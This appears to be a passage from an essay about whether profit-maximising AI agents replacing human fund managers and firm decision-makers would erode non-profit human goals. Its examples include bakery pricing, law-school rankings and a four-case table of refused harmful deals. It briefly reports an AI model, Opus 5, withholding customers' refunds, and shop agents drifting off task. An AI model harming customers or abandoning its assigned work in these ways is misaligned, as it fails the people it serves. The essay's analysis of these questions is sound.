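### Whether competition punishes other aims

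Yudkowsky writes that if you try to play by different rules, "you'll just lose". This happened to law schools devoted to serving poor local communities, which the ranking formula didn't count. Schools that kept to such missions fell in the rankings, and donations and applicants' interest fell too. Most gave up their missions, even where the staff's values may not have changed.

Alexander's floating trading platforms could probably also be built without anyone losing sight of their goals. New York and London are about 5,600 kilometres apart, so news of a price in one city takes at least 19 thousandths of a second to reach the other. A computer halfway between them could receive prices from both in half that time and detect a mismatch before anyone in either city. The engineers would want their salaries and the investors their pensions, and a fund might pay for a platform simply because it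 would otherwise lose trades to a rival that had one.

Whether a person or an AI agent makes a firm's decisions can matter because competition usually leaves firms some choice. Suppose a bakery sells 200 loaves a day at $3 each, every loaf costs $1 to make, and each 10-cent price cut would sell ten more loaves. Its daily profit is $400, the highest it can be. If it charges $2.90, it sells 210 loaves and makes $399. The baker gives up $1 a day, and her customers gain about $20. *What Do Shareholders Want?* shows that small cuts from the most profitable price generally cost a firm much less than its customers gain. The paper estimates that if grocery chains gave customers' benefit a tenth as much weight as profit, they would lose 1% of their profits before fixed costs, and customers would gain 20 times that amount.

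Investors may also punish firms for good behaviour less than theory predicts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When Will Investors Vote for Socially Beneficial but Costly ESG Policies?* describes an experiment in which the prospect of a costly social policy generally raised demand for a firm's shares, and the higher share price largely made up for the cost. Part of the increase seems to have come from participants competing for control of the vote, so ordinary shareholders might not be as well compensated.

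Managers have some room to pursue aims other than profit, and AI agents could reduce it. If rival bakeries' agents match every price cut and waste nothing, a baker who pays her staff a little extra will find it harder to stay in business. Replacing one manager in a fiercely competitive market may change little, but replacing most of them could make competition fiercer for those who remain.

### How a manager's goals can return

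Suppose the bleakest account is true and the fund manager now cares only about her return. She still gets tired and has to eat and sleep. Her daughter may ask what the smelter does to the town, or an old friend may stop calling. Any of these could remind her of something she used to want.

Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram to explain how people correct their goals. They live with a goal for a while, and if they feel bored or listless, they can take this as a sign that it suits them badly. People who change careers in a midlife crisis are doing this on a large scale. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, Nguyen did something similar when he gave up career metrics to follow his own curiosity. But he notes that a capitalist who is "all-in for money" can be energetic and wholehearted, and such a person may never feel bored enough to reconsider.

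Managers also retire, and newcomers replace them. If careers last 25 years and the job takes ten years to drive out a newcomer's aims besides profit, two-fifths of managers will still have such aims at any moment, even if nobody who loses them ever regains them. When a firm copies an AI agent trained only for profit, the copies never go through a period of having other aims.

In the gaming model, a manager who cares only about profit is probably still somewhat reluctant to cheat, because she can feel shame or fear without a higher purpose. The goals she recovers may not be admirable. If Hanson is right about how quickly values drift, her successors' goals may not even resemble ours. But those goals will still belong to people with bodies, and usually with families and neighbours.

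### Whether an AI agent could recover human goals

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. If so, an agent that pursues only profit won't come to share human goals merely by becoming more intelligent.

Readers of Alexander's essay argued about this in 2016, before today's language models existed. One argued that evolution gave people their interest in new goals and in the meaning of existence by accident, and that a machine was very unlikely to acquire the same interests by chance. Another later said that if people built an AI system to imitate human intelligence, it would probably resemble humans to some extent.

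Some resemblance between AI agents and people is more likely than it seemed then, because language models learn from human writing and the resemblance no longer depends on chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to take part in a cartel on ethical grounds, in words a person might have used. But Opus 5, which also learned from human writing, withheld customers' refunds.

It is also unclear what would prompt an agent to reconsider. The manager gets hungry and her daughter asks questions without anyone arranging it. An agent running a fund receives prices, reports and instructions, and if these all concern profit, it may encounter nothing else for years. The two agents in Anthropic's shop did drift from business into nightly messages about eternal transcendence, which shows that agents can leave their task unprompted, but not that they would remember what the customers wanted.

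A developer that decided its agents had become too single-minded could retrain them and update every copy overnight, which nobody can do with ten thousand managers. Human goals may therefore be easier to restore in AI agents than in people, if somebody in charge wants to restore them and knows how. Without such intervention, those goals seem less likely to return in AI agents than in people.

### When an AI agent keeps to human goals better

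An AI agent might also keep human goals in view better than a human manager does. The trustees could write down what they want for the teachers and have the agent reread it before every large trade. Another agent could check each year whether the quarterly target still served that purpose. People often mean to do this and don't. Nguyen has heard many people say that they started wearing a step counter for their health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten about that goal. An AI agent also needn't want to outrank other fund managers, a kind of desire that Keynes thought might have no limit.

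AI agents might even reduce the need for crude targets. Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter to explain why large institutions like numbers. The English once measured land in hides, each enough to support an average family. A hide in a fertile valley was smaller than one on poor land, so only people who knew the area could say how big it should be. Distant officials could manage acres much more easily, though acreage is a worse guide to how well a family can live on the land. Similarly, trustees can't read long letters from forty thousand teachers, so they rely on a return figure. An AI agent could read them all, but it is unclear whether it would act on them faithfully, since most of the business simulations have told agents to maximise a single number.

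An agent that keeps to a stated goal can still fail the people who stated it, just as Midas suffered from getting exactly what he asked for. Nguyen objects to fixed metrics partly because people can't adjust them as they learn what suits them. An agent that still followed a 2026 instruction perfectly in 2046 might have the same fault. The trustees would have to keep revising the instruction, which they could do well only if they knew what they wanted. They also couldn't assume that the agent's priorities would stay the same, since Trhlik and colleagues found that models' priorities shift with the task.

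### Replacing the manager in four cases

Suppose a fund manager sees 100 deals a year that are legal and profitable but harmful, such as a loan to a smelter that harms a nearby town. If she keeps her goals in mind, she refuses 40. If she has lost sight of them, she refuses only five, perhaps because she is ashamed or because her daughter has asked about the town. An AI agent with human goals refuses 40, and one without them refuses none. With these invented numbers, replacing the manager with an agent that lacks human goals leads to 40 more harmful deals a year if she kept her goals in mind, but only five more if she had lost sight of them. An agent with human goals would accept 35 fewer than a manager who had lost sight of hers.

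| Manager | AI agent that replaces her | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has her goals in view | Has human goals | 40 | 40 |
| Has her goals in view | Lacks human goals | 40 | 0 |
| Has lost sight of them | Has human goals | 5 | 40 |
| Has lost sight of them | Lacks human goals | 5 | 0 |

When the manager and the agent both have human goals, the trustees can choose between them on other grounds, such as cost and which of them a court could punish. They should still worry that any mistake in the agent's version of human goals would be shared by every fund using that agent.

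Replacing a manager who keeps her goals in mind with an agent that lacks those goals causes the loss Alexander described. The trustees might not notice the loss, because the fund would accept another 40 profitable deals a year and its returns would probably rise.

An agent with human goals would do better than a manager who had lost hers, but it might not keep the job. It would turn down 35 deals that she would have accepted, and trustees who, like her, cared only about returns could replace it with an agent that refused nothing.

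The claim that replacement removes nothing assumes that neither the manager nor the agent has human goals. Even then, replacing the manager with an agent cuts refusals from five to none, and the gap can grow. Suppose one in 20 such managers recovers her goals each year and keeps them. After ten years, about 40% will have recovered their goals, and the managers will refuse an average of 19 deals each. The agents will still refuse none unless someone retrains them.

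These cases aren't equally likely. People who have lost sight of their goals are poorly equipped to give an AI agent better ones, so fund managers who have forgotten the teachers they invest for will probably choose an agent that ignores the teachers too.

### The economic alignment problem

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, make a similar argument about the whole economy. They say we can hardly expect AI to serve human wellbeing if we build it in an economic system that doesn't, so aligning AI means aligning the economy first. They fear that building very advanced AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would in effect train it to pursue growth, and that it might treat people as one more resource.

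They would replace optimising with satisficing, which means meeting several requirements without pushing any one goal to an extreme. Trustees might ask for a return of at least 4%, a limited risk of large losses and no investments that poison a town. The agent couldn't make up for failing one requirement by doing better on another. This is close to Aristotle's idea that a household can have enough. For the economy as a whole, O'Neill and colleagues propose meeting everyone's basic needs within environmental limits. They also favour caps on resource use, not-for-profit AI laboratories, and specialised tools over agents that make decisions for people.

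They also compared 417 occupations. In estimates from 2013, jobs that were easier to automate tended to be less satisfying and meaningful. In estimates from 2023, which account for language models, this pattern weakened or even reversed. Teachers, therapists and senior executives were among the workers whose jobs were exposed. AI could therefore take over many jobs in which people care about more than their pay.

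The argument that a growth-seeking economy will produce growth-seeking AI moves too quickly. Developers train language models on human writing and people's approval, not on national income. The same economy produced Claudius, which gave away its stock, and Opus 5, which held back refunds. But owners still influence agents through the instructions they write and the models they buy, so an economy that rewards only profit could produce many agents that pursue only profit. The case against growth in rich countries also relies partly on the disputed claim that extra income does little for people whose needs are already met. In 2013, the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers reported that they had found no level of income beyond which wellbeing stops rising.

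The proposals make most sense if people still know their goals but competition stops them from pursuing those goals. An agent that stopped once it had enough would fall behind one that didn't, as the law schools did when they kept to their missions. A cap on energy use would restrain both agents, and human managers too, whatever their goals. But people have to vote for the cap, and those who had really forgotten what they wanted money for would have little reason to.
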